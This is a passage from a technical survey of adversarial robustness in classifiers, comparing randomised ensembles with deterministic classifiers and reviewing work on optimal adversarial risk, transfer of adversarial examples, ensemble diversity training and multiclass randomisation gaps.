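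The set of all classifiers meets this condition, and so does any family of nested regions, since the union of two nested regions is the larger one and their intersection is the smaller. Half-planes do not, because two of them can intersect in a wedge, which is not a half-plane. If two neural networks each return 1 when their score is positive, the either rule uses the maximum of their scores and the both rule uses the minimum. Networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can compute the maximum and minimum exactly. The family of all ReLU networks, with no limit on size, therefore meets the condition, but the networks of one fixed architecture generally do not.

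### The lowest risk any classifier can reach

If the defender may use any classifier, the lowest possible risk depends only on the data and the attacker's budget. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, calculate this minimum using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

Suppose an input with label 0 and an input with label 1 are at most 2ε apart. The attacker can move both to their midpoint. A fixed classifier returns a single label there, so it gets one of the two inputs wrong. A randomised classifier that returns 1 there with probability p errs with probability p on the label-0 input and 1 − p on the label-1 input. The expected number of errors is still one, so randomising can only shift the error from one input to the other.

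The attacker wants to form as many such pairs as possible, using each input only once. If the two classes are equally common and the attacker can pair off a share m of each, every classifier has a risk of at least m/2. Pydi and Jog show that fixed classifiers can achieve or approach this bound. In terms of transport, 1 − m is the smallest share of one class that has to move farther than 2ε when that class is moved onto the other.

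For finitely many inputs of equal weight, this follows from König's theorem in graph theory. Suppose we draw a line between every two inputs that have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. The theorem implies that the largest number of pairs the attacker can form equals the smallest number of inputs the defender must give up to remove every line. Any two remaining inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so their ε-balls do not overlap and one fixed classifier can label all the remaining balls correctly.

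In Meunier and colleagues' example on a line, the attacker can pair every input at 0 with one at −1 or +1, so no classifier, randomised or not, can have a risk below 1/2. The classifier that always predicts −1 achieves this risk, but the best random choice between the two members does not. In the four-point example, the point with label +1 is more than 2 away from all the others, so the attacker cannot form any pairs. The "both" rule achieves the lowest possible risk, which is 0.

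### Whether a best classifier exists

The risk has an infimum over all classifiers, but this does not guarantee that any classifier attains it. Without an attacker, the defender can minimize the risk by choosing the likelier label at each point. Under attack, the label at one point affects the errors on all inputs within ε of it, so the defender cannot choose labels one point at a time.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that for two classes in ordinary d-dimensional space, some fixed classifier reaches the lowest adversarial risk. They also prove that there is a best attack among those that move no input by more than ε, and that this classifier and attack form a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. The result holds for any norm and for classes with unequal probabilities. In more general spaces, they guarantee only that fixed classifiers come arbitrarily close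 to the lowest risk.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They take a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the lowest value, select a subsequence whose decision regions converge once each is expanded by ε, and show that the limit has the lowest risk. Their theorem requires at least one class to have a density, so it does not cover the examples above, where the data lie at a handful of points. It also shows that there is a best classifier for which every point labelled 1 lies in some ball of radius ε that has label 1 throughout, so the region labelled 1 has no thin spikes or isolated specks. The extended version corrects two errors in the theorem statements of the original conference paper.

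Two classifiers that are both optimal among all classifiers cannot gain anything from a draw between them. With an even draw, the either and both rules have an average risk equal to that of the draw, which gives

R(either) + R(both) = η₁ + η₂ − p₁

where η₁ and η₂ are the members' risks and p₁ is the share of matching-pennies inputs. If both members already have the lowest possible risk, neither rule can be below it, so p₁ must be zero and both rules must be optimal too. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves the corresponding statement for regions: the union and the intersection of two optimal decision regions are also optimal.

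Training may not find an optimal classifier even when one exists. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) examines convex losses, a common smooth substitute for the error count. Under a mild assumption about the data, minimising such a loss under attack is certain to minimise adversarial risk only if the optimal classifier is unique, apart from regions where relabelling points does not change the risk. Frank also gives examples in which several optimal classifiers have different error rates on unperturbed data, so a defender who could choose among them would lose less ordinary accuracy.

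### Why mixtures win in Pinot and colleagues' game

Pinot and colleagues claim that a mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier, which seems to contradict the claim that an optimal deterministic classifier exists. The next table compares the assumptions behind both claims.

| Work | Attacker | Permitted fixed classifiers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Pays a penalty for perturbing | Sign of any continuous function | For every fixed classifier, some mixture is better |
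| Meunier and colleagues | Pays nothing within the budget | A chosen family, possibly small | The optimal mixture is never worse than the best fixed classifier in the family |
| Pydi and Jog | Pays nothing within the budget | Practically any decision region | A fixed classifier reaches the lowest risk |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Pays nothing within the budget | Practically any decision region | The same, if one class has a density |

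The disagreement comes from the penalty in Pinot and colleagues' game, not from a shortage of good fixed rules, since the permitted classifiers are nearly as varied as those of Pydi and Jog. Suppose the attacker loses 0.3 for each input it moves, and half of the matching-pennies inputs have label 0 and half have label 1. Against an even draw, the attacker succeeds half the time and scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per input. Against the either rule, it scores 0.7 on each label-0 input and leaves the others alone, for an average of 0.35. The both rule gives the same average. The draw is better than the two fixed rules here because the attacker takes the full penalty on every input it moves but succeeds on only half of them. Without the penalty, the attacker's average score is 0.5 in all three cases.

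The penalty also explains why Pinot and colleagues find no pure-strategy equilibrium while Pydi and Jog find one. When the attacker moves two inputs with different labels to their midpoint, a fixed classifier still labels one of them correctly. Moving that input doesn't directly benefit the attacker, but it stops the defender from doing better by relabelling the midpoint. An attacker penalized for each move has no reason to make this one, so the defender gains by relabelling. Pydi and Jog attribute the different results to the penalty.

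Even without a penalty, showing that some mixture beats every fixed classifier may not show that mixing helps. If a family has no best classifier, each fixed classifier is also beaten by another fixed classifier. A mixture has a real advantage only if its risk is below the infimum of the fixed classifiers' risks.

### What the better rule costs

Defenders of randomising can reply that nobody trains over the set of all classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge that the existence results do not apply directly to restricted families, such as linear classifiers or networks with a given number of layers. A vote among five networks is in effect one network about five times as large, and the theorem does not guarantee that any single network of the original size is as robust as picking one of the five at random.

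This reply is strong when the alternative to the draw is one network of the same size. It is much weaker when the defender has already trained the ensemble, because a defender with M equally likely members can test each of the M possible votes under attack and keep the best without further training.

The other reply is that a fixed vote may have to run every member, while the draw runs only one. Stopping the vote once the remaining members cannot change the outcome saves some computation. Under the either rule, the vote can stop if the first member answers 1. With two accurate members and equally common labels, this takes about 1.5 runs per prediction. With M members and a bar of one vote, it takes about (M + 1)/2 runs, so ten members would require more than five times as much computation as a random draw.

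## The case that members fail together

A random draw and a fixed vote both need members that make different mistakes under attack. One view is that members usually fail together, because classifiers trained on the same task learn similar decision boundaries. If so, matching-pennies inputs would be rare, and the defender's method of combining members would matter little.

### What a transfer rate measures

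Most of the evidence concerns transfer, which occurs when a perturbation made for one classifier also fools another. Transfer shows that the two classifiers share a vulnerability at that input. Even when a perturbation doesn't transfer, a different one within the budget may fool both. For example, if two flat decision boundaries are at right angles and equally far from the input, a single perturbation can cross both once the ℓ2 budget is about 1.41 times that distance.

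When perturbations transfer poorly between ensemble members, that is only weak evidence that the members fail separately. Perdomo and Singer's five ImageNet networks had about 70% accuracy against perturbations designed for one of them, but for 64% of the images, a single perturbation could fool all five.

### Early measurements

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked five ImageNet networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) with 100 images that all five labelled correctly. They made perturbations for one network and tried them on the other four, which on average labelled about 20% of the images correctly. Perturbations transferred about as well between different designs as between similar ones. ResNet-50's accuracy was 17% against perturbations made for VGG-16, and 18% to 21% against those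 made for the other ResNets.

These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 of the 255 brightness steps. At least one value must therefore change by about 23 steps or more, nearly three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2 still fooled the network they were made for, but transferred poorly. This would be expected if the members' boundaries lie in somewhat different directions, so that a perturbation has to be large to cross several of them.

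Liu and colleagues also found that the decision boundaries of different networks aligned well, even though their loss gradients, the directions in which each network's error grows fastest, were close to perpendicular. Both can be true because a gradient describes a network only very close to an input, and a large perturbation goes beyond that region.

Making a network return a particular wrong label is harder. Perturbations made for this purpose on a single network almost never produced the same wrong label on another. Liu and colleagues therefore attacked several networks at once. As the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) sets out, the attacker minimises

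−log( Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x′, l′) ) + λ‖x′ − x‖

where Jᵢ(x′, l′) is the probability that network i assigns to the chosen label l′ at the perturbed image x′, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and λ sets the price of a larger perturbation. A large share of the resulting images then produced the chosen label on a network that the attacker had not used. The attack also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose model and training data were unknown to the team. If the weights equal a randomised ensemble's drawing probabilities, the sum is a smooth version of the probability that the ensemble returns l′, so essentially the same attack can be aimed at a random draw.

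### How much two networks share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many perpendicular directions an attacker can use at one input. If the loss rises at a constant rate, an attacker whose perturbation budget is k times the smallest that works can use k² such directions, rounded down and limited by the number of input values. The more of these directions each network has, the more likely two networks are to share some.

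They tested pairs of networks on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In each pair, they made perturbations for one network, the source, with an ℓ2 budget of 5. The other network was the target. They also tested random combinations of these perturbations on both networks.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular perturbations that fool the source | 44.3 | 15.2 |
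| Of these, how many also fool the target | 24.9 | 2.2 |
| Random combinations that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random combinations that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The paper's headline figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the pair of fully connected networks. The convolutional networks, which are more like the image classifiers in the rest of this field, shared only about two. Both figures would be lower with a smaller perturbation budget, because the count grows with the square of the budget.

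The team then measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. Starting from a test image, they moved in a straight line until each model changed its label, and compared the two distances. They used three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest image of another class, and towards a random point with a different label. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image in all three directions, even when one model was a neural network and the other a simple linear classifier.

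In the adversarial direction, an undefended network's decision boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and a second undefended network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. An attacker who overshoots the first boundary by about 20% will therefore typically cross the second as well. When the second network was adversarially trained, the distance between the boundaries rose to 0.63 and the required overshoot to about 38%, but the attacker's budget of 5 was still more than enough.

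This comparison provides little evidence about modern robust networks because Tramèr and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training. They suspected that it hid useful gradients from the attacker without moving the decision boundary much.

*TREND* (2020) reports an objection to explaining transfer by close boundaries, namely that transfer is often asymmetric. In Liu and colleagues' results, for example, perturbations made for ResNet-152 left GoogLeNet with 11% accuracy, while those made for GoogLeNet left ResNet-152 with 39%. But boundaries that face similar directions can produce this asymmetry if one is farther from the image than the other. A perturbation that reaches the farther boundary will usually cross the nearer one, while a perturbation that crosses the nearer boundary may not reach the farther one. The objection therefore rules out coinciding boundaries but not roughly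 parallel ones.

### Features that every network learns

Networks could have similar decision boundaries because they learn the same patterns from the data. Tramèr and colleagues tested a perturbation that uses no information about any model. To attack classifiers that distinguish the digits 3 and 7, they moved each image a distance of 4 in the direction from the average of its own class to the average of the other.

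| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The difference between the class averages helps tell the digits apart, so every accurate model seems to rely on it to some extent, and an attacker can exploit it against all of them.

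Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into a general explanation. They define a feature as a function that assigns a number to each input. With labels −1 and +1, a feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true under the worst perturbation within the attacker's budget. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful improves ordinary accuracy, so networks learn it, but a small perturbation can reverse its sign. If different networks learn the same features of this kind, a perturbation that reverses them will fool all the networks.

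Their main experiment shows that these features carry information about ordinary images. They perturbed each training image until a network took it for another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, a dog relabelled as a cat still looks like a dog. A new network trained only on these images classified about 44% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the small perturbations, because the visible content was paired with the wrong label. The original network's perturbations transferred most to the architectures that learned best from these images.

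This explains why transfer is common, but transfer is not inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a counterexample by adding a pattern to two centre pixels of the same digits. The two pixels had opposite signs in images of a 3 and the same sign in images of a 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model can classify the images perfectly by multiplying the two pixel values. An attacker could fool the linear model by perturbing the rest of the image and the quadratic model by perturbing the two pixels, but neither perturbation fooled the other model.

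An attacker could still fool both models by combining the two perturbations, and the combination's ℓ∞ norm would be no greater than that of the larger perturbation. So even without transfer, this pair would have few matching-pennies inputs under ℓ∞, though it could have more under ℓ2.

### Training members to differ

If members fail together because they learn the same features, the defender can try to train them to learn different ones. Four methods do this in different ways.

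*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (**ADP**). ADP acts on the members' outputs and does not directly control where the decision boundaries lie. For each training image, it removes the true label's probability from each member's output and scales the remaining probabilities to form a vector of length 1. The objective rewards a large volume spanned by these vectors, which is zero if two members divide the remaining probability among the wrong labels in the same proportions. A second term rewards uncertainty in the averaged prediction. Members can therefore all predict the right label while ranking different wrong labels second.

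**GAL** (gradient alignment loss), from Kariyappa and Qureshi's *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), works on the members' gradients. For each pair of members, it computes the cosine of the angle between their loss gradients at a training image. It then penalises

log Σ exp(cosine similarity of members i and j)

with the sum running over all pairs. The exponential gives the most similar pair the greatest weight, so training mainly pushes apart the two members whose gradients are most alike.

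**DVERGE**, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), targets the features that ensemble members use. It takes two training images, say a ship and a frog, and perturbs the ship within a small budget until one member's internal activations resemble those that the frog produces. The perturbed ship then contains features that this member associates with frogs. DVERGE trains the other members to label the image "ship", so that they learn not to rely on the features that fool the first member. Each member serves in turn as the source of these images.

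TRS (transferability reduced smooth ensemble), by Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), also penalises similar gradients, but it uses the absolute value of the cosine between them, so the penalty is lowest when they are perpendicular. It adds a penalty on the largest gradient found in a neighbourhood of each training image, which makes the members smoother, meaning that their gradients change less from point to point.

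### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

The TRS paper proves an upper and a lower bound on the probability that a perturbation transfers. Both bounds depend on the members' smoothness, their ordinary losses and the similarity of their gradients. A short calculation under ℓ2 shows why the upper bound needs smoothness.

Suppose that two members' loss gradients at an input have length B and cosine similarity S, and that neither gradient changes by more than β per unit of distance. A perturbation δ of length ε can then raise member i's loss by at most gᵢ·δ + βε²/2, where gᵢ is its gradient. Adding the two members' inequalities gives

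total rise ≤ δ·(g₁ + g₂) + βε² ≤ εB√(2 + 2S) + βε²

If each loss has to rise by at least Δ before its member errs, a perturbation can fool both only if

Δ ≤ εB√((1 + S)/2) + βε²/2

When β is zero, the bound reduces to the earlier formula for two flat boundaries, r / cos(θ/2), with r = Δ/B. Lower similarity then raises the budget an attacker needs. But the second term on the right does not contain S, so if β is large, the bound permits a shared perturbation however different the gradients are.

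For B = Δ = 1, the inequality excludes shared perturbations up to these lengths:

| Gradient similarity S | Flat loss (β = 0) | Curved loss (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 1.41 | 0.87 |
| −1 (opposite) | any length | 1.41 |

With a curved loss, even members whose gradients point in opposite directions may share a vulnerability to a perturbation of length 1.41. A method that penalises only gradient similarity can meet its objective by making the gradients vary sharply around the training images, which increases β and weakens the guarantee. The lower bound implies that attacks are likely to transfer between smooth members with similar gradients and low ordinary losses.

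However, enforcing smoothness makes the results harder to interpret. Penalising the largest gradient near each image is close to adversarial training, so a TRS ensemble may be robust because each member is more robust on its own. The ensemble's overall accuracy under attack does not show how much of its robustness comes from this and how much comes from differences between members.

### Claims and later attacks

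The claims made for these methods differ in strength, and the weaker claims have generally been easier to sustain. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL against attackers who have no access to the ensemble and must work from a substitute network. An improvement in that setting is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker with full access. Yang, Zhang and colleagues showed that DVERGE reduces transfer between members. They also combined it with adversarial training to improve robustness against an attacker with full access.

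Later tests refuted the claim that ADP is robust against attackers with full access. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, including ADP, and circumvented all of them. The original attacks on ADP used too few steps to find the best perturbations, and stronger attacks removed most of the measured robustness. The members' different probabilities for the wrong labels had made the ensemble harder to attack with a short search but had not removed the shared vulnerabilities.

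A defender who trains members to differ should therefore not measure success by how well attacks transfer between members, since the training optimises something close to that. It is easier to make perturbations crafted against one member fail on the others than to make every perturbation within the budget fail on at least one member, and only the second condition creates matching-pennies inputs.

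### Choosing among many good models

A defender can also look for different members among existing models. For many tasks, a large number of models are almost equally accurate but use different features. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an institution can respond to an attack on its current model by switching to another from the set, without retraining.

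Switching to another model can reduce errors on a set of attacked inputs only if the two models disagree on some of them. Their error rates can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree, so a replacement that almost always agrees with the attacked model will fail almost as often. Disagreement is not sufficient, because with more than two labels both models can be wrong in different ways.

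For linear models under ℓ2, Hsu and colleagues calculate that a perturbation of length η aimed at a model with weights ŵ reduces the margin of a model with weights w by exactly η‖w‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and ŵ. At 60°, the reduction is half what it would be at 0°, and at 90° it is zero. Shifting the boundary without turning it leaves θ at zero, so it doesn't lessen the reduction, as with the parallel boundaries discussed earlier.

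They tested the idea on six tabular datasets, including records used to predict reoffending and loan defaults. For each, they computed between about 100,000 and 1.5 million near-optimal decision trees and attacked the best one. Trees that disagreed more with it on the original data tended to be more accurate on the attacked data. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four.

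Hsu and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects the defender to switch trees and so targets several at once. From trees trained on 100 examples, they selected up to ten that disagreed as much as possible, then searched exhaustively for changes that fool all of them. As the number of trees grew, the attack became weaker against the best, the average and the worst tree. This is some of the most direct evidence that a set of accurate models can lack shared vulnerabilities. But when the defender picks a tree at random, the attacker only has to fool as many trees as possible, not all of them, so the result does not show how often such an attack would succeed. The trees are also very small models on data with few features, which gives the attacker much less scope to change the input than an image would.

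The results for images are less encouraging than Hsu and colleagues suggest. They took ten near-optimal classifiers of animal photographs and attacked each in turn with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 97.3% to 44.0% on the attacked classifier and to 61.7% on the other nine. They describe this as poor transfer because switching to another classifier recovers almost 18 points. But the other nine still lost two thirds as much accuracy as the attacked one. All ten share a frozen image-processing network and differ only in small added components and the layers that follow, which probably explains much of the shared loss.

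Hsu and colleagues also prove bounds on how often majority votes fail, and these bounds depend heavily on whether members fail independently. Suppose each member fails on 30% of attacked inputs. If the failures are independent, a vote among 51 members fails on at most about 1% of those inputs. If the failures of any two members have a correlation of up to 0.1, the bound stays above 34% however many members vote, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement over a single member. Independence is implausible here because an attacker who knows the ensemble will look for perturbations that make its members fail together.

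Using varied models can also reduce privacy. In the tree experiments, an attacker who saw more of the near-optimal models could reconstruct the training data more accurately, and a varied selection of trees leaked more than a selection of similar ones. Designers of a defence who assume the attacker knows every member have to accept this leakage.

### Transfer between robust classifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that training for robustness itself makes defences fail together. Their attacker has full access to one public defence but cannot even query the target. The main tests use an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 500 images that every system under comparison labels correctly without an attack. They chose this small budget because the 16/255 budget common in transfer studies can damage an image enough that many networks misclassify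 it for unrelated reasons. The attack is a standard gradient method with no features added to improve transfer.

The team also tested purifiers, which clean an image before passing it to a classifier. They made perturbations using one purifier and tested them on eight others, including blurring, JPEG compression and methods based on image-generating diffusion models. The attack succeeded 58% to 96% of the time. The abstract reports an average of 80.4%, which includes a test without a purifier. A defender who chose among the eight purifiers at random would be wrong on about 79% of the images.

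That figure does not apply to ensembles of separately trained classifiers, because all the purifiers fed the same undefended ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier does not guarantee transfer, since perturbations made using a simple averaging filter fooled the system only 7.4% of the time when it used DiffPure, one of the diffusion-based purifiers. This shows that the purifier matters, but not that the attack would have transferred equally well with a separate classifier for each purifier.

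The test of adversarially trained classifiers is more relevant here. It used four ImageNet networks, two convolutional (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B). The next table gives the networks' error rates under perturbations made for each one. The last column is the average of the other four, which is the error rate of picking one of the four networks uniformly at random under the same perturbations.

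| Perturbation made for | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% | 14.1% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% | 13.8% |

The transfer rate between different networks averages only 5.8%. OPS, an attack designed to transfer, did about the same, at 5.9%. Both rates are far below the 80.4% for purifiers, and it is hard to conclude from them that an attack that fools one network will fool the whole family.

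The transfer rates are still compatible with a great deal of shared vulnerability. ResNet-50 and Swin-B are almost equally robust, so an even draw between them would gain from nearly any share of matching-pennies inputs. Suppose the attacks found every image on which each network is vulnerable. Perturbations made for Swin-B fool ResNet-50 on 7.0% of the images, and none of these can be in a matching-pennies configuration, because either the same perturbation fools both networks or Swin-B is not vulnerable there. At most 25.2% of the images can then be in that configuration. The share could also be zero, if perturbations that nobody looked for fool both networks. The risk of the draw could therefore be anywhere from 19.7% to 32.3%, and the transfer rates alone do not narrow this range.

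An even draw among all four networks seems to offer little advantage over using ConvNeXt-B alone. A perturbation made only for ViT-B gives the draw an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.2% for ConvNeXt-B under an attack designed for it. An attacker who targets all four networks together would do at least as well against the draw. Much of the draw's weakness comes from the networks' unequal strength, since each of the others has more than twice the risk of ConvNeXt-B. These attacks ran for only ten steps, so all the figures could rise under stronger attacks.

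### Whether robust training brings boundaries closer

Raw transfer rates don't reliably show whether robust training makes networks more alike, because a robust network is harder to fool with any perturbation. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the transfer rate by the target's error rate under an attack designed for it. This normalised rate averages about 18% for the four robust networks. Perturbations made for an undefended ResNet-50 fooled the other three undefended networks only 2.8% of the time. Normalising barely changes that figure, because an attacker with full access can fool an undefended network on practically every image. Robust networks thus share a larger proportion of their vulnerabilities, although they have fewer overall.

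The team also compared the networks' gradients. For each brightness value in an image, they recorded whether raising it would noticeably increase the loss, noticeably reduce it or do neither. Maps from two undefended networks had almost no similarity, and neither did maps from an undefended and a robust network, but maps from robust networks were consistently similar. In the robust networks, the sensitive values were concentrated on the objects in the image. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation: if adversarial training removes the features that a small perturbation can reverse, the networks have fewer features to choose from.

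Under ℓ∞, the signs in these maps determine how easily an attacker can make progress against two members at once. If their boundaries were flat, two undefended networks whose gradients agree in sign on only half of the values would have a joint distance about twice the single distance. But undefended networks have such small single distances that twice that distance may still be well within the budget. Robust networks have larger single distances but agree on more of the signs. The size of the range of budgets in which a random draw helps depends on both the single distance and the sign agreement, so greater similarity does not by itself mean fewer matching-pennies inputs at a given budget.

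The robust networks' similarity is clearer with a larger perturbation budget. At 16/255, average transfer between them rose from 5.8% to 37.2%, and the normalised rate rose from about 18% to 43%. Some of the increase may come from general damage to the images, as Wang and colleagues caution, but it is also consistent with decision boundaries close enough together that a larger perturbation crosses both when a small one would cross only one.

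A shared training method may matter more than a shared architecture. Perturbations made for an undefended ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and those made for the robust network fooled the undefended one 5.6% of the time. Among the robust networks, ViT-B and Swin-B came from the same study of adversarial training for transformers, and each was the most effective source of perturbations against the other.

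The overlap was much greater in systems that answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues combined one language model with FARE, SimCLIP and TeCoA, three robust versions of CLIP, a network that turns images into numerical descriptions. Perturbations made for FARE fooled SimCLIP on 11.6% of the questions, compared with 12.8% for perturbations made for SimCLIP itself, so preparing the attack on the wrong model made it only slightly less effective. With TeCoA, the normalised rates were between 43% and 51%.

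Robust training seems to make networks' remaining vulnerabilities more similar, though the evidence comes from a few models and from perturbations made for one model at a time. Wang and colleagues recommend training defences to have different vulnerabilities, but they did not test any ensemble trained this way.

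## Whether the answer changes with more than two classes

With two labels, a defender who may use any classifier gains nothing by randomising, because some deterministic classifier is at least as robust as any randomised one. This result does not hold with three labels. The two-label proof sets a threshold on the probability of label 1, and with three labels that probability alone no longer describes a randomised classifier. CIFAR-10 has ten labels and ImageNet has a thousand, so the two-label result does not settle whether randomising helps on either dataset.

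### Three inputs that clash in pairs

The smallest counterexample has three equally common inputs, each with a different label, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 1. With an ℓ2 budget of at least 0.5, the attacker can move any two inputs to the same point. A fixed classifier returns a single label there, so it can be robust at only one of the three inputs, and its risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can return each of the two labels with probability 1/2 wherever two ε-balls overlap, and the correct label in the rest of each ball. It is right at least half the time on every input, so its risk is 1/2.

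Randomising stops helping at a budget of 1/√3, or about 0.58. At that budget or above, the attacker can move all three inputs to the centre of the triangle, where the probabilities of the three labels add up to 1, so no classifier has a risk below 2/3. As with matching pennies, randomising helps only within a range of budgets, and here the top of the range is 15% above the bottom.

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, analysed this example in detail, and Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, found it independently. Dai and colleagues also allow the three inputs to hold unequal shares of the data. The best fixed classifier then has an accuracy equal to the largest share, while the best randomised one reaches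 1/2 or the largest share, whichever is higher. Randomising therefore helps only if no input holds half the data or more. (The paper prints these values as losses, but they are accuracies.)

### The conflict hypergraph

Dai and colleagues build a conflict hypergraph from a finite dataset and a perturbation budget ε. A hypergraph is like a graph, except that its edges, called hyperedges, can join any number of vertices instead of only two. In the conflict hypergraph, the vertices are the data points, and a set of points forms a hyperedge if their labels all differ and their ε-balls share at least one point. The conflict graph keeps only the hyperedges that join two points, which for the usual norms are the pairs of differently labelled points at most 2ε apart.

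The triangle has the same conflict graph at budgets of 0.55 and 0.6, with an edge between every two points. But whether randomising helps depends on the hypergraph, which has a hyperedge containing all three points only at 0.6.

To turn the hypergraph into a limit on accuracy, let ωᵢ be the share of the data at point i, and let qᵢ be the lowest probability with which a classifier returns the correct label anywhere in the ball around i. The classifier's robust accuracy is the sum of ωᵢqᵢ. The attacker can move all the points of a hyperedge to one location, where the probabilities of their labels add up to at most 1. The best robust accuracy is therefore at most the value of this problem:

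maximise Σᵢ ωᵢqᵢ, subject to Σ qᵢ ≤ 1 over the points i of each hyperedge

A classifier can also reach this value. Given any numbers qᵢ between 0 and 1 that satisfy the constraints, the classifier at each location x assigns each label a probability equal to the largest qᵢ among the data points with that label whose balls contain x. The points that supply these values form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and any remainder can go to any label.

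For a fixed classifier, every qᵢ is 0 or 1. The problem is then set packing, which means choosing the heaviest set of points with no two in the same hyperedge, and is NP-hard. For a randomised classifier, qᵢ can take any value from 0 to 1. This gives the fractional version of set packing, a linear programme that standard software can solve efficiently given the list of hyperedges.

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) compares the binary and multiclass problems. It defines the randomisation gap as the lowest risk of any fixed classifier minus the lowest risk of any randomised one. This gap depends only on the data and the budget, whereas the matching penny gap is defined for a given set of ensemble members.

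### Five points in a ring

Their main example has five equally likely points arranged in a ring, each with a different label. Each point's ball overlaps only the balls of its two neighbours, so no three balls share a point and the largest hyperedges are the five neighbouring pairs.

A fixed classifier that is robust at one point cannot be robust at either neighbour. It can be robust at no more than two of the five points, for example the first and the third, so its lowest possible risk is 3/5.

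For a randomised classifier, each neighbouring pair gives a constraint: q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1, and so on round to q₅ + q₁ ≤ 1. Every qᵢ appears in two of the five constraints, so adding them gives 2(q₁ + … + q₅) ≤ 5. The accuracy is (q₁ + … + q₅)/5, so it is at most 1/2. Setting every qᵢ to 1/2 achieves this bound, so the lowest risk is 1/2 and the randomisation gap is 1/10.

Two classifiers are enough for the optimal draw. Wherever two balls overlap, let f₁ return the label of the clockwise point and f₂ the label of the other, and let both return the correct label in the rest of each ball. The attacker can fool f₁ by pushing any point clockwise and f₂ by pushing it the other way. Each classifier alone therefore has a risk of 1, but no perturbation fools both, so all five points are in a matching-pennies configuration and an even draw has a risk of 1/2. No fixed classifier can match this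 draw, unlike in the two-label case, because none has a risk below 3/5.

An attacker who doesn't know the classifier does best by pushing each point to one of its two overlaps, chosen with equal probability. Both labels then appear equally often in each overlap, so every classifier is wrong at least half the time. An attacker who sees a fixed classifier before moving can raise its risk to 3/5. The randomisation gap is therefore the attacker's gain from moving second, which an optimal mixture removes.

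If the five points are the corners of a regular pentagon with sides of length 1, the lowest risks under ℓ2 change with the budget as follows.

| Budget ε | Best fixed classifier | Best randomised classifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from 0.50 up to 0.81 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| from 0.81 up to 0.85 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/15 |
| 0.85 and above | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 |

With a budget of 0.81, the attacker can move any three consecutive corners to the same point, and with 0.85 it can move all five there. Below 0.81, three labels are enough for the same gap, because labelling the corners A, B, A, B and C in order around the ring also gives neighbours different labels.

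### Four points without a gap

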